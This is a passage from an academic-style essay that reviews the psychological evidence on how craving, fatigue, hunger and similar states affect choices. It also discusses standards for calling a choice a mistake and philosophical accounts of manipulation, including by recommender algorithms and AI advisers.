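The economist George Loewenstein argued that calm people underestimate how differently they will feel and act when they are hungry, craving a drug or sexually aroused, which he called the "hot-cold empathy gap". Ariely and Loewenstein (2006), in *The Heat of the Moment*, describe several earlier studies of it. In one, heroin addicts said how much they would value an extra maintenance dose a week later. Those who had just had their usual dose valued it about half as highly as those still waiting for theirs. In another, hungry people were more likely than people who had just eaten to choose a high-calorie snack for a set time in the future.

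These results are some of the best evidence for the situational account. A craving is a good reason to want a dose now but hardly a reason to want one next week, so at least one group of addicts must have misjudged what the dose would be worth to them, although we can't tell which from the comparison.

Ariely and Loewenstein's own experiment is better known but less useful here. They asked 35 male Berkeley students to answer questions on a scale from 0 (no) to 100 (yes), either in their ordinary state or while masturbating. The main comparison used the 24 who answered in both states. When aroused, they found most of the twenty sexual activities they were asked about more appealing. For example, their average answer to whether they could enjoy sex with someone they hated rose from 53 to 77. They also became more willing to have unsafe sex and to do morally questionable things to get sex.

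The choices were all hypothetical, so none of them could turn out badly. Imhoff and Schmidt, in *Sexual Disinhibition under Sexual Arousal*, point out that the aroused students also had a harder task, because they had to switch between pictures, questions and a scale for rating their own arousal. Students who stopped paying attention might have clicked roughly at random, which would pull the average towards 50. On the questions where arousal was expected to raise the answers, the average did rise from 36 to 53.

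Imhoff and Schmidt therefore ran two laboratory experiments in which 84 and 86 students of both sexes listened to erotic or neutral stories. Arousal made them say they were more likely to do risky or disreputable sexual things, with a *d* of 0.94 for men and 0.51 for women in the first experiment, and 0.48 and 0.67 in the second. These figures exclude students whose reported arousal didn't match the story they had heard. With everyone included, the effects were weaker, and the effect in the second experiment was no longer statistically significant. *Love on the Brain*, a replication with 91 men and women, also found a smaller effect than the original.

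The stories didn't change what students said about nonsexual misbehaviour. So arousal probably makes one kind of thing more attractive, rather than weakening people's judgement in general. If other visceral states work in the same way, a manipulator has to match the state to the product. Hunger, for example, may make it easier to sell someone a doughnut but not a mattress.

Some evidence suggests that arousal also affects decisions about money. Kim and Zauberman (2013) found that sexual cues make people more impatient for money because a delay seems longer to them. But impatience isn't a mistake in itself, since someone who takes £50 today instead of £60 next month may have a use for it today. The choice is suspect only if they took the £50 because the month seemed longer than it is.

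### The rise and fall of ego depletion

Ego depletion, the supposed draining of willpower through use, was meant to be much more general. After Roy Baumeister and his colleagues proposed it in 1998, researchers usually tested it by having people spend a few minutes on a task that needed self-control, then giving them a second task to see if they did worse. Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016) recall in *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications* that their meta-analysis of the published studies found a medium-sized effect (*d* = 0.62). But other researchers found signs of bias among the smaller studies, and when they corrected for it, the effect almost vanished.

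*A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect*, by Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues (2016), reported results from 23 laboratories that ran the same experiment, with the methods fixed in advance, on a total of 2,141 people. The effect size (*d*) was 0.04, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.15, so the data fit a very small effect or none.

Baumeister, in *The Triumph of Ego Depletion*, objects that the replication used a quick computer task that mostly failed to deplete people, and so didn't really test the theory. He adds that, to the small extent that it did deplete them, the results were what the theory predicted. The objection has some merit, since a task that isn't tiring shouldn't be expected to leave people tired. But the theory becomes hard to refute if every failed replication counts as a failure to deplete people.

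Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021), in *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, tried to avoid the problem by asking depletion experts to suggest the tasks. Some of the 36 laboratories had people cross out the letter "e" in a text under easier or harder rules, then measured how long they persisted with unsolvable puzzles. The others had people write a story, with or without difficult restrictions, then answer questions that take careful thought. Among 3,531 participants, the effect size (*d*) was 0.06, which was not statistically significant. The data were four times as likely if there was no effect as if there was a modest one of around 0.3.

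These results leave out the 30% of participants whom the laboratories excluded under rules set beforehand. With everyone included, the *d* was statistically significant but still tiny, at 0.08. Baumeister therefore regards the study as mixed. Englert and Bertrams (2021) say in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion* that it settles nothing either way. But an effect this small would be of little use to a manipulator, even if it is real.

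In an exploratory analysis, Vohs and colleagues also found a larger effect among people who said they were more fatigued, which suggested that the tasks had been too short. Dang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Ego Depletion*, tested 2,078 people in 14 samples after 30 to 40 minutes of a much harder task, looking away from a sudden signal instead of towards it. Participants then had to press a key for some signals and hold back for others. This time the effect was clear, with a *d* between 0.31 and 0.35 and hardly any variation between samples.

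Baumeister thinks this settles the matter in his favour. Inzlicht, in *Congratulations, You've Discovered Fatigue*, finds the result convincing but thinks Dang and colleagues have shown that long mental effort is tiring, which people already knew. The original claim was that brief acts of self-control, such as refusing a cookie, drain a special resource. According to Inzlicht, the new result doesn't support the older findings that brief depletion affects impulse buying and other decisions. Researchers would have to retest each one with about 320 participants.

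Inzlicht seems to be right about this. Baumeister now calls ego depletion "a kind of fatigue", so he and Inzlicht disagree less about what happens to tired people than about whether the old experiments showed it.

There is also some evidence that fatigue makes people less cautious when responding. *Strong Effort Manipulations Reduce Response Caution* reports four preregistered studies with 686 people. After a very demanding task, participants settled on answers with less evidence in a Stroop task, where they had to name the colour of a word's ink and ignore the word itself. A tired shopper might similarly click "accept" before reading all the terms, but the studies did not test this.

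### What this does to Cholbi's argument

Cholbi's 2014 argument relied on ego depletion as psychologists then understood it. *Manipulation, character, and ego depletion* discusses his example of a shopper who has decided against chocolate and cigarettes. After an hour of comparing prices, recipes and nutritional labels, the shopper finds both at the checkout and gives in. Cholbi calls this "ambient manipulation" because the supermarket's layout brings about the purchase even if no one is there to encourage it.

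This works only if an hour's shopping depletes people and depleted people give in to things they had decided against. The replications of 2016 and 2021 make the first claim doubtful. Dang and colleagues' result gives it a little support, since an hour is longer than their task. But choosing soup is much easier than suppressing a reflex for forty minutes, and most people can stop and look at their phones while they shop. The second claim has even less support, because pressing a key by mistake is very different from buying cigarettes.

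Aaron Brooks, replying to Cholbi, notices another gap. If depletion makes people reluctant to make *any* effort of will, it isn't clear why they would give in to temptation instead of doing nothing. A tired shopper might not bother to pick up the chocolate. Cholbi answers that depletion produces desires that stop people from recognizing their own better judgement, but Brooks finds it unclear how this would work.

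Brooks's point matters for the test cases because tiredness may help some influencers and hurt others. A tired person watching an autoplay feed has to make an effort to stop, so their tiredness should help the platform. But a customer has to open the app and place a bet to use a betting bonus, and one who is merely tired might go to bed instead. The betting company probably depends more on the customer's wish to win back lost money, which is more like a craving than fatigue.

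So Cholbi's argument is now conditional. If a firm wore people down enough to make them act against their own judgement, it would be manipulating them according to the situational account. Timeshare presentations that last until nine at night may well do this, but an ordinary trip to the supermarket probably doesn't.

### The hungry judges

The most famous evidence about tired decision-makers comes from real parole hearings in Israel. Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso analysed 1,112 rulings by parole boards, which broke for a snack and for lunch. Glöckner's *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* (2016) describes how a prisoner's chance of a favourable ruling fell from about 65% at the start of a session to almost nothing at the end, then returned to 65% after the break. Danziger and his colleagues cautiously suggested that tired or hungry judges fall back on the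 easy answer, which is to refuse.

Glöckner calculates that a fall from 65% to 5% would be an effect of *d* = 1.96, about six times the effect Dang and colleagues found after half an hour of exhausting work. *Impossibly Hungry Judges* (Nautilus, 2017) objects that hunger can't plausibly have such a large effect.

Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard soon pointed out that the order of the cases isn't random. People involved in the hearings told them in interviews that prisoners without lawyers usually go last, and such prisoners are less likely to get parole anyway. Danziger and his colleagues replied that the decline remained when they took legal representation into account. Glöckner notes that they didn't say whether the decline was still as large.

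Glöckner's own explanation is that judges avoid starting cases that would run into a break, which doesn't require them to be tired. Favourable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average and unfavourable ones 5.2. Suppose a judge has five minutes left before lunch. In Glöckner's simulation, only 12% of favourable cases would fit, compared with 46% of unfavourable ones. About 36% of all cases are favourable, so out of 100 cases, roughly 4 favourable and 29 unfavourable ones could go ahead. Only about 13% of the rulings just before lunch would then be favourable, even if the judge decided every case correctly.

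This requires the judge, or someone in the office, to guess roughly how long a case will take. Danziger and his colleagues say the judges don't know the details of the next case. But when Glöckner removed the guessing, a smaller decline of about 15% remained. It remained because the original analysis had dropped the last 5% of rulings in each session, and long, favourable cases were more likely to come last.

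Hunger may still affect judges, and Glöckner claims only that the original figure is too high. But it's hard to say how much of the decline is due to hunger. We also can't tell from the rulings whether the judges decided *worse* late in the session. If a board would refuse a prisoner just before lunch but release the same prisoner just after, one of the two rulings must be wrong, but it might be the lenient one.

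The same caution applies to findings that both Baumeister and Inzlicht accept, such as doctors prescribing more unnecessary antibiotics at the end of the day. This is closer to choosing worse, since prescribing a useless drug is a mistake by medical standards. But patients who come late in the day may differ from those who come early, just as prisoners do.

### Hurry, distraction, lost sleep and money worries

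There is good evidence that hurry changes how people gamble. In *The effect of fast and slow decisions on risk taking* (2017), Michael Kirchler and colleagues made some of their more than 1,700 participants choose within seven seconds and others wait before choosing. The hurried participants took fewer risks with gains and more with losses. It is hard to say which group chose better, because they differed in how much risk they accepted. The result also may not apply to a countdown timer on a mattress website, which gives people much more than seven seconds.

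In *Economic Rationality Under Cognitive Load* (2020), Andreas Drichoutis and Rodolfo Nayga tested directly whether distraction makes people choose worse. Participants memorised a number while dividing a budget between two uncertain payments at various prices. The researchers checked whether any stable set of preferences could explain all of a person's decisions, and whether the person had picked dominated options. Memorising the number made people worse at reasoning problems, but no more inconsistent in their choices and no more likely to pick a dominated option.

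Lost sleep clearly impairs attention. In a 2010 meta-analysis of short-term sleep deprivation, Julian Lim and David Dinges found a large effect of about 0.78 on lapses in simple attention. The effect on accuracy in reasoning was only about 0.13 and not clearly different from zero. The study closest to the 2 a.m. offer may be *Sleepiness, choice consistency, and risk preferences* (2017), in which Marco Castillo, David Dickinson and Ragan Petrie assigned people to sessions at a time of day that either suited them or didn't. People at the wrong time of day took more risk, but their choices were about as consistent as everyone else's.

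The evidence on money worries is mixed. In 2013 Anandi Mani and colleagues reported that Indian sugarcane farmers did worse on reasoning tests before the harvest, when they were short of money, than after it. But Leandro Carvalho, Stephan Meier and Stephanie Wang found no such difference in 2016, when they randomly assigned low-income Americans to be surveyed before or after payday. Those surveyed before payday were more impatient for money, which is sensible when the rent is due, but their decisions were no worse.

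These results count against the situational account, but less than they seem to, because a test of consistency compares the choices a person makes in *one* state. A bettor who accepted every terrible offer at 2 a.m. and refused every one at noon would be consistent each time. Testing the account requires a comparison between states, like the one with the heroin addicts. Researchers could make the same real offers to the same people when they were calm and after a run of losses, then ask them a week later which of their answers they stood by.

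### Staying away from the dessert cart

People act as if situations affect how well they choose. *Situational Strategies for Self-Control* (Duckworth, Gendler and Gross, 2016) gives examples of people who change their situation instead of relying on willpower at the moment of temptation: a partygoer who sits far from the drinks, a dieter who asks the waiter not to bring the dessert cart, and a student who goes to the library without a phone.

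One model of self-control orders strategies by how early they come. As *Self‐control strategies to reduce meat consumption* explains, a person trying to eat less meat might choose a vegetarian-friendly restaurant or bring a meat substitute to a barbecue. If they are already looking at a menu with steak on it, they can still look at the other dishes or think about their health. Suppressing the desire by willpower is the last resort. The model implies that the earlier strategies should work better, because they can prevent the struggle from starting.

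The evidence that these strategies work better is mixed, though. The Association for Psychological Science's *Effective Self-Control Strategies Involve Much More Than Willpower, Research Shows* quotes Loewenstein's caution that many studies of self-control strategies were small and brief, so the benefits may not last or work for larger groups.

These habits are still evidence of what people believe about themselves. The dieter who sends the cart away loses an option and presumably expects to choose better without it. Someone confident of choosing equally well either way would have no reason to send it away, except perhaps to avoid the discomfort of sitting next to a cake they won't eat. People could also be wrong about which situations are dangerous. If Loewenstein is right about the empathy gap, they will tend to take too few precautions, because they decide on them when calm.

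### How large the effects are

The table gives the size of each effect and what the researchers measured. The figures aren't directly comparable, since holding back a key press is very different from valuing a drug.

| State | What changed | Size | Did people choose worse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug craving | Value of a dose next week | About double | Yes, or they did when not craving |
| Sexual arousal | Stated willingness to take sexual risks | *d* of 0.48 to 0.94, less with everyone included | Not measured |
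| A short self-control task | Later self-control | *d* of 0.04 to 0.08 | Not measured |
| 30 to 40 minutes of hard mental work | Holding back a response | *d* of 0.31 to 0.35 | Not measured |
| Lost sleep | Lapses in attention | About 0.78 | Not measured |
| Memorising a number | Consistency of choices | No effect found | No |
| Waiting for payday | Impatience for money | Varied with the task | No sign of it |

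The best-supported claims are that cravings distort what people think they will want later, and that prolonged effort and lost sleep impair attention and control. There is fairly good evidence that sexual arousal changes what people say they would do, at least in sexual situations. It is very doubtful that brief depletion causes bad choices, or that hunger does so in judges. Hurry and money worries change what people choose, but there is little evidence here that they make the choices worse.

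These effects are also much smaller than the one in the worked example of the 2 a.m. offer, where acceptances rose from 5% to 40%. If people's readiness to accept follows a bell curve, that rise would require a *d* of about 1.4. If fatigue like that in Dang and colleagues' experiments affected betting in the same way, it would raise acceptances only from 5% to about 9%, and the expected loss per offer from 1 to about 1.9 instead of to 8.

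This is a small change for any one customer, and most would still decline. But the company would get nearly twice as many acceptances by waiting until people were tired. If it sent a million offers, about 44,000 people would accept who would have refused when rested.

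## By what standard a choice counts as bad

In the worked example of the 2 a.m. offer, accepting left the bettor 20 worse off by their own standard, but the 20 was an assumption. With a real bettor, somebody has to find out whether accepting was a mistake. There are at least five ways to do this, and they can lead to different conclusions about the same bet.

### Five ways to judge a bet

One way to judge a bet is to ignore what the bettor thinks and look at how their life goes, for example by tracking their savings, their health or their answers to a questionnaire about mood. This works well enough when someone loses their home to gambling, but somebody has to decide what to track, and the bettor may care about something else. In *Recommended Selves*, Brown (2026) imagines Rosa, who is often in a bad mood but finds purpose in her work with autistic children, and Jamal, a cheerful investment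 banker who occasionally worries that he spends his life making the rich richer. A standard based on mood alone would count Rosa's career as a worse choice than Jamal's.

Another standard is what the bettor would have done with all the relevant facts. Researchers can explain the odds to some bettors and not to others, then compare how many in each group accept. This detects mistakes that come from ignorance, but plenty of people who know the odds still bet. Informing people neutrally is also hard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that nutrition labels might lead people to choose food for health rather than taste, and that a surgeon who gives both the survival rate and the fatality rate still has to say one first.

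A third standard is what people endorse on reflection. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished between wanting something and wanting to want it. For example, a smoker can crave a cigarette and wish the craving would go away. By this standard, a bet is bad if the bettor would rather not have the desire behind it. The obvious way to find out is to ask, but asking can create the attitude it is meant to uncover. Brown describes a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents and really wants to paint. Brown says we can imagine that her frustration began only when a colleague asked whether she had always seen herself as a lawyer. With a different colleague, she might have stayed content.

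Researchers can also let people bind themselves in advance. A bettor who sets a limit at noon that stops them from betting after midnight has shown what they want for their later self by acting rather than by answering a survey. But at noon the bettor may not know everything that will matter at midnight, and may be too strict or too optimistic.

Consistency is the least presumptuous standard, because it requires no view about what anyone should want. But an inconsistency doesn't show which answer is wrong, as with the heroin addicts' two valuations of the same dose. People can also choose badly and still be consistent, for example by losing their wages every night.

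### Paying people to use their phones less

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, applied the advance standard to phones. They recruited American adults with Android phones through Facebook and Instagram adverts that didn't mention phone use, and analysed the 1,933 who completed the study between March and July 2020. An app recorded how long participants spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. At the start, the total averaged 153 minutes a day.

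The economists offered a randomly chosen quarter of the participants about $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use during one three-week period. Separately, they gave a random 60% a tool for setting daily time limits on each app. A new limit took effect only the next day, so people were always limiting their future use. When the time ran out, the app closed, and most people couldn't reopen it right away.

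The payments cut use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. After the payments stopped, people who had received them still used the apps 19 minutes a day less for the first three weeks and 12 minutes a day less for the next three. This suggests that use is partly a habit, so using less now makes it easier to use less later.

The limits cut use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. Nobody paid participants to set them, but 89% at some point set limits that would have reduced their earlier use, and 78% still had such limits in the final three weeks. On average, participants were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three more weeks. They presumably expected to choose better with it, like the dieter who sends the dessert cart away.

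Allcott and colleagues acknowledge that people sometimes accept this kind of commitment because they are confused or want to please the researchers. Those reasons are less likely to explain limits that people kept for twelve weeks. However, the surveys guided participants in setting limits that matched their stated ideal, and the tool would probably have had less effect without this help.

The experiment also shows why information isn't enough, since people may not act on what they know. Participants who were going to be paid knew three weeks in advance, and they correctly predicted that the reduction would last after the payments ended. If they had acted on this knowledge of habits, they would have started cutting down early to make the paid weeks easier. According to the economists' model, they should have cut about 16 minutes a day while they waited, but they cut only about 2.

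### How 24 minutes becomes 31%

The economists' main estimate is that self-control problems cause 31% of the use they measured. In the first three weeks of the limits, use fell by about 24 minutes a day. The economists assume that the limits removed all temptation, so they count those 24 minutes as how much more people had been using each day than they would have chosen in advance.

A payment of $2.50 an hour cut use by 56 minutes, so it would take about $1.09 an hour to cut the excess 24 minutes. In the model, people therefore act when they choose as if each hour were worth $1.09 more to them than they thought beforehand.

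Habit then increases the excess. The economists estimate that one extra minute a day in a three-week period directly adds about 0.34 minutes a day in the next period, 0.10 in the one after, and so on, for a total of roughly 0.49. These added minutes also strengthen the habit, so in the long run each minute of temptation becomes 1 ÷ (1 − 0.49), or about 1.96 minutes. The 24 minutes therefore become about 48, which is 31% of 153.

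The experiment measured about half of the 48 minutes directly, and the rest comes from the model. There is some reason to doubt the modelled half. If habits worked as the model assumes, the effect of the limits should have grown as people's habits weakened, but it shrank slightly. But most of the alternative assumptions the economists tried gave larger estimates.

Participants also vary widely around the average. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, estimates that self-control problems account for less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

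### Which self is right

All of this assumes that people's earlier plans show what they really want. In the model, a person values an hour on Facebook at one amount beforehand and a higher amount at the time, and the economists call the difference temptation. But the same data on minutes would also fit the opposite explanation. People making plans could be forgetting how pleasant it is to see what their friends are doing, in which case the limits made them use their phones 24 minutes too little.

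We need evidence from another standard to choose between these descriptions. The payments raised a survey index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, a small improvement. It came mostly from better concentration and less distraction, with no clear change in happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression. The limits had a smaller effect on the index, which may have been due to chance, but people who had them were more likely to say that their phone made their life better. This evidence slightly favours the earlier self.

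On average, people also said they wanted to use their phones less, but by a smaller amount. About 42% said they had used their phones the right amount, and almost everyone else said too much. Those who said too much wanted to cut their use by 34% on average, which is about 20% averaged over everyone. However, the question was about all phone use rather than the six apps.

Even if the earlier self is right, the loss from the mistake is small. Most of the extra minutes were nearly worth having, so the economists put the loss at about 22 cents a day per user, or $4.62 over three weeks. That adds up to around $20 billion a year across American users, but Allcott and colleagues stress that people can overuse something and still be better off with it than without it. They also can't say how the loss builds up over years, because people who used these apps less might gain peace of mind or might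 miss their friends.

The 31% isn't an estimate of manipulation either. Participants limited whole apps, so the experiment can't show how much of the excess is due to particular features such as autoplay or infinite scroll. The policy brief suggests a way to find out. It calls a feature addictive if users would reject it when choosing in advance, and merely engaging if it makes them want to allow themselves more time in future. A platform could ask its users every Sunday whether they want autoplay that week. If many turned it off and then watched less, leaving it on would look much more like the 2 a.m. offer.

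### Calling other people's choices mistakes

People who study bad choices are often well-educated and dislike gambling and junk food. In *Phishing for Phools*, the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller described many sales practices as manipulative. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sarah Skwire objected that they inferred manipulation because they found the customers' choices too irrational to explain in any other way. If seeming irrational is enough to show that a choice was manipulated, anyone who disapproves of what poor people buy can claim that someone manipulated them into it and offer to choose for them.

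The natural standard is the person's own. If someone spends three hours a day on Instagram, doesn't want a limit and is still happy with that a month later, they aren't making a mistake by that standard, even if their doctor disapproves. Instagram then isn't manipulating them under the situational account, because their loss is zero.

This reply doesn't fully solve the problem, since people have several attitudes and an observer still has to pick one. An economist who always sides with the self that makes plans may just prefer planners. It is safer to call a choice a mistake only when several of the person's own attitudes agree that it was one. They often did in the phone experiment, where both the payments and the limits improved people's survey answers two to three times as much among those who had said at the start they wanted to cut down, or who had reported more signs of addiction. When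 someone's attitudes conflict, it is probably better to say we don't know whether they chose badly.

### Influence that changes the standard

A harder objection is that an influencer can change what the person wants. Suppose a user joins a video site wanting to watch half an hour a day, and two years later wants two hours and gladly watches that much. They choose perfectly by their current standard but waste ninety minutes a day by the standard they had when they joined. The formula for loss gives either answer, depending on which standard we use.

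Allcott and colleagues face the same problem. They estimate that people would use the apps 75 minutes less a day if the apps weren't habit-forming, but they don't treat habit as a mistake in itself, because it may reflect learning or time invested in friendships. By their measure, a platform that made people want more of it would cause no overuse as long as it never tempted them to exceed their plans.

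We can't always judge a choice by the standard the person held before being influenced, or by the one they hold afterwards. A brainwashed person is delighted to have been brainwashed, so their approval is no evidence that the change was good. But a good music teacher also changes what students want, and a twelve-year-old who hates Bach can't judge beforehand whether it would be good to love him.

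The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, doubts that anyone can draw a principled line between guidance and manipulation. Byrnes wants to build AI systems that help people achieve their goals without manipulating them. But people work out their long-term goals as they go, and what they conclude depends on whom they talk to and what they hear. An AI system that talks to people will inevitably affect their goals, so it needs some way to tell guidance from manipulation.

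Byrnes thinks people usually judge whether influence is manipulation by asking whose free will an action came from. If Bob lies to you about what a button does and you press it, we trace the press back to Bob. This treats a person's will as uncaused, but every desire has causes, such as an empty stomach, an upbringing or last week's conversation. The better someone can predict you, the less sense it makes to say that a choice started with you. People also tend to say "counsel" for influence they like and "manipulation" for influence they don't, which is why the title of *How to Win Friends and Influence People* doesn't use the word "manipulate".

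Byrnes then considers several replacements. Comparing what someone wants with what they would have wanted if left alone doesn't work, because even a plain fact can change what a person wants. Comparing it with what they would conclude after unlimited reflection may not give a definite answer, and a person who reflected forever might go mad. An adviser could try not to care what the person ends up believing, but a good teacher cares whether students understand. Byrnes tentatively concludes that manipulation has no precise definition that would be useful for building safe AI.

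### Replies to Byrnes

Max Harms, whose work Byrnes discusses, replied by separating plans from basic values. If an adviser tells you the shop is closed, you change your plan but still want what you wanted before. If the adviser tells you vivid stories about suffering pigs until you care more about pigs, your values have changed. Harms would let an AI system do the first but not the second. Byrnes conceded that he may have overstated his criticism of this idea. But the rule is strict enough that it would also stop the system from teaching anyone to love Bach.

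Another commenter suggested checking whether the result depends on the listener's values. A manipulator who wants a world full of pink ponies will talk everyone into choosing pink ponies, whatever they cared about before. With honest advice, people who start with different values should make different choices. An advantage of this test is that researchers could try it on groups with known values. But a warning that a bridge has collapsed also leads everyone to the same choice, so agreement is at most a reason for suspicion.

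Others used what people accept in advance as the standard. Many people refuse heroin although they know they would enjoy it and want more, because they don't consider it a legitimate way to change their minds. People do consent to therapy and coaching. Somebody objected that quite a few clients later decide their coach manipulated them.

A more elaborate proposal, which one commenter attributes to the research group ARC, is to consult many possible future selves. Suppose an advert is so persuasive that anyone who sees it wants to fill the world with paperclips. The future self who saw it would approve, but most of your possible future selves didn't see it and would be horrified. This method handles brainwashing well, but it does less well when an experience would make you fonder of cats and nothing would have the opposite effect, because the verdict then depends on how much weight you give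 to the futures in which you have that experience.

None of these replies provides the exact boundary Byrnes is looking for. He has a special reason to want one, since a very capable AI system might find and exploit any gap in the definition. People who judge ordinary cases can use a vague boundary, as they do with "reckless" or "unfair". The problem also arises mainly when influence lasts a long time. A bonus offer at 2 a.m. hardly changes what a bettor values in life, so we can judge the bet by the standard they had at noon. But if someone has watched a feed every day since the age of thirteen, there may be no earlier standard worth using, and the situational account then gives little guidance on which of their choices are bad.

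### Asking people how they want to change

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, suggest asking people about the change in their preferences. A *meta-preference* is a preference about one's own preferences. For example, someone might like a film but wish they didn't, and one of the two authors dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them. People also have preferences about how their preferences change. They may be happy to acquire a taste by reading about it, but not because a company decided to give it to them.

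On this view, recommender systems should be allowed to change what people like, because some users welcome it, but a system that could predict the effect of a recommendation should ask first. Ashton and Franklin compare this to film ratings, which warn viewers about a film's content before they watch it. For example, if a betting app told new customers that people who use it for six months usually want to bet more often, and asked whether they would like that to happen to them, most would probably say no.

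This improves on asking only what people want now. Meta-preferences also tend to be more stable. The sight of a burger restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy. But meta-preferences can change too, for instance after a serious illness, and Ashton and Franklin admit that a system could influence them first and then get honest consent to everything else. Asking about preferences for changes in meta-preferences would only move the problem up a level. Each level may be harder to influence than the one below, but Ashton and Franklin leave that open.

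### Tricks that help

Even with the right standard, the situational account has a problem with helpful influence. Suppose a phone company secretly slows Facebook after half an hour, and its customers go to bed when they had planned to. This has the same effect as the limits in the experiment. On the situational account, the two are alike because people choose better by their own standard in both cases. Most customers would probably see a big difference between setting a limit themselves and discovering that the company had set one for them.

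The cafeteria is a milder case. The manager could test whether the shelf helps by asking 100 customers to write down the day before what they want for lunch. Suppose 30 take the salad when it is on the bottom shelf and 45 take it at eye level. If 12 of the extra 15 had written "salad" and 3 had written "pie", placing the salad at eye level mostly gets people to do what they had planned, but it moves three away from their plans. If the manager earns a bonus for each salad, a fifth of the extra bonus comes from people choosing worse, compared with all of the extra profit from the 2 a.m. offer. By the situational account, the shelf is therefore slightly manipulative.

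That seems a sensible verdict on the cafeteria, where little is at stake and anyone can still take the pie. It is less convincing about Tonya, whom Irving kept away from her abusive partner with an invented story. His lie makes her choose worse if we judge by what she wants while she is tempted, but better if we judge by the decision she made when she left. The earlier decision is surely the better guide here, so his lie still doesn't count as manipulation on the situational account.

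A defender can say that Irving's wrong was lying. This fits Sophie Gibert's view that wrongful manipulation is wrong only because it infringes some other right. That view is harder to apply if Irving nags Tonya for a week instead, because it isn't clear which of her rights he would be infringing.

Tonya's loss under the formula is still zero even if, as the defender could also point out, her own standard includes not being lied to by friends. Suppose staying away is worth 10 to her, going back is worth 1, and being lied to is worth −2. Once Irving has lied, the options are worth 8 and −1. The lie lowers both values equally, so staying away is still the better option, and she loses nothing by choosing it.

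People's preferences about how they are influenced do explain what is missing. If Tonya had told Irving in January, "If I ever start to waver, say whatever you have to," his lie in March would look more like a screen-time limit than a betrayal. If she had told him never to lie to her, the lie would be worse than it already seems. We could therefore add a second test, that influence is also manipulative if it works by a means the person would have refused in advance. This classifies Irving and the phone company correctly. But defenders of the account would then have to explain why failing either test should be called manipulation, as they ask people who define manipulation as trickery or pressure to do.

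## Whether manipulation needs someone who intends it

Irving knows that he is lying to Tonya, and the cafeteria manager knows why the salad is at eye level. But perhaps nobody behind an autoplay feed meant to exploit its viewers. If manipulation requires an intention, it is hard to say whether anyone is manipulating them, and if so, who.

### Why intent seems necessary

*Manipulative Actions* describes a case in which the psychologist B. F. Skinner's students supposedly agreed to pay attention to him only when he stepped towards the door, and he was soon lecturing from the hallway. Suppose instead that the students had no plan, and looked up more when he was near the door only because the light was better there. He might have drifted the same way for the same psychological reason, but nobody would say the students had manipulated him.

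Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024) describes Daniel, who has been sober for three months, since leaving a partner he used to drink with. At dinner he sees someone who looks a lot like his ex, and suddenly wants to get drunk. The sight has changed his desires without engaging his reason, but the stranger hasn't manipulated him.

If manipulation requires an aim, neither case counts as manipulation. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) describes manipulators as targeting and exploiting people's weaknesses, and it is hard to target something unintentionally.

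It is less clear what the manipulator has to aim at. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk points out that a cafeteria manager wants students to eat healthy food and at most accepts their thoughtlessness as a side effect. Similarly, a betting company that sends offers at 2 a.m. wants customers to accept, whether or not they think carefully first. If a manipulator must aim at the mistake itself, the betting company doesn't count as one, although a liar does.

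### Recklessness, hidden motives and not caring

Marcia Baron sets a weaker requirement, which *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) summarises. In her view, manipulators need only intend to achieve some aim and be reckless about how they do it, and they needn't be aware of any intention to manipulate. A betting company would fit this description if it tried sending offers at different hours, found that those sent at 2 a.m. sold best, and never asked why.

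Kate Manne argues that even a manipulator's motive can be unconscious. In one of Manne's examples, Joan gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. She seems to be trying to manipulate them into feeling guilty, although she doesn't consciously intend to. But Joan still has a motive, and it is much harder to say what an unconscious motive would be in software.

Klenk thinks manipulators don't care whether their methods reveal reasons to the listener. A persuader wants people to act because they see good reasons to. In Klenk's view, a persuader would therefore have chosen a different method if theirs hadn't revealed reasons to the listener, and would have chosen only methods that do. Anyone who fails either condition is manipulating. Klenk compares this indifference to what Harry Frankfurt calls bullshit, speech by someone who doesn't care whether it is true.

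Klenk's account covers people who sulk or charm others without any scheme, because they just want to get their way. It also covers the 2 a.m. offer, because the company chose the hour to increase sales. But choosing noon for the same reason would also be manipulation, and so would wearing cologne on a date. Klenk can accept this, because on this account manipulation is often harmless, for example between lovers or when parents deal with small children. Still, the account doesn't explain why 2 a.m. seems so much worse than noon.

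### When nobody at the company meant it

In "Manipulative Machines", Jessica Pepp and co-authors ask what people could mean when they say an algorithm is manipulating them. Cardiff University's article, a short version of the argument, describes an imaginary engineer at Instagram who builds software to recommend videos and adverts that users will find interesting, and measures interest by viewing time and clicks. After some training, the software shows users of all kinds far-right videos urging insurrection, along with adverts for guns. Some viewers sympathise, and others are horrified but can't look away.

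People who call this manipulation might mean that the engineer is manipulating the viewers, but the engineer expected the software to show people things they already liked. Another option is to drop intention and define manipulation as any influence that bypasses people's rational decision-making, which would mean that the stranger at dinner manipulated Daniel.

Pepp and co-authors add a condition to the second definition: the behaviour must exist partly because it tends to influence people in this way. The software shows the videos partly because they keep people watching longer than they would rationally choose to. But the effect on Daniel doesn't explain why the stranger's face looks the way it does.

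This test separates the two cases well, but it may count too many things as manipulation. A newborn's cry gets parents out of bed without much reasoning, and babies presumably cry as they do partly because such cries got earlier generations of parents to respond. By this test, babies manipulate their parents. The situational account avoids that result, since a baby would do just as well if its parents thought it over and chose wisely.

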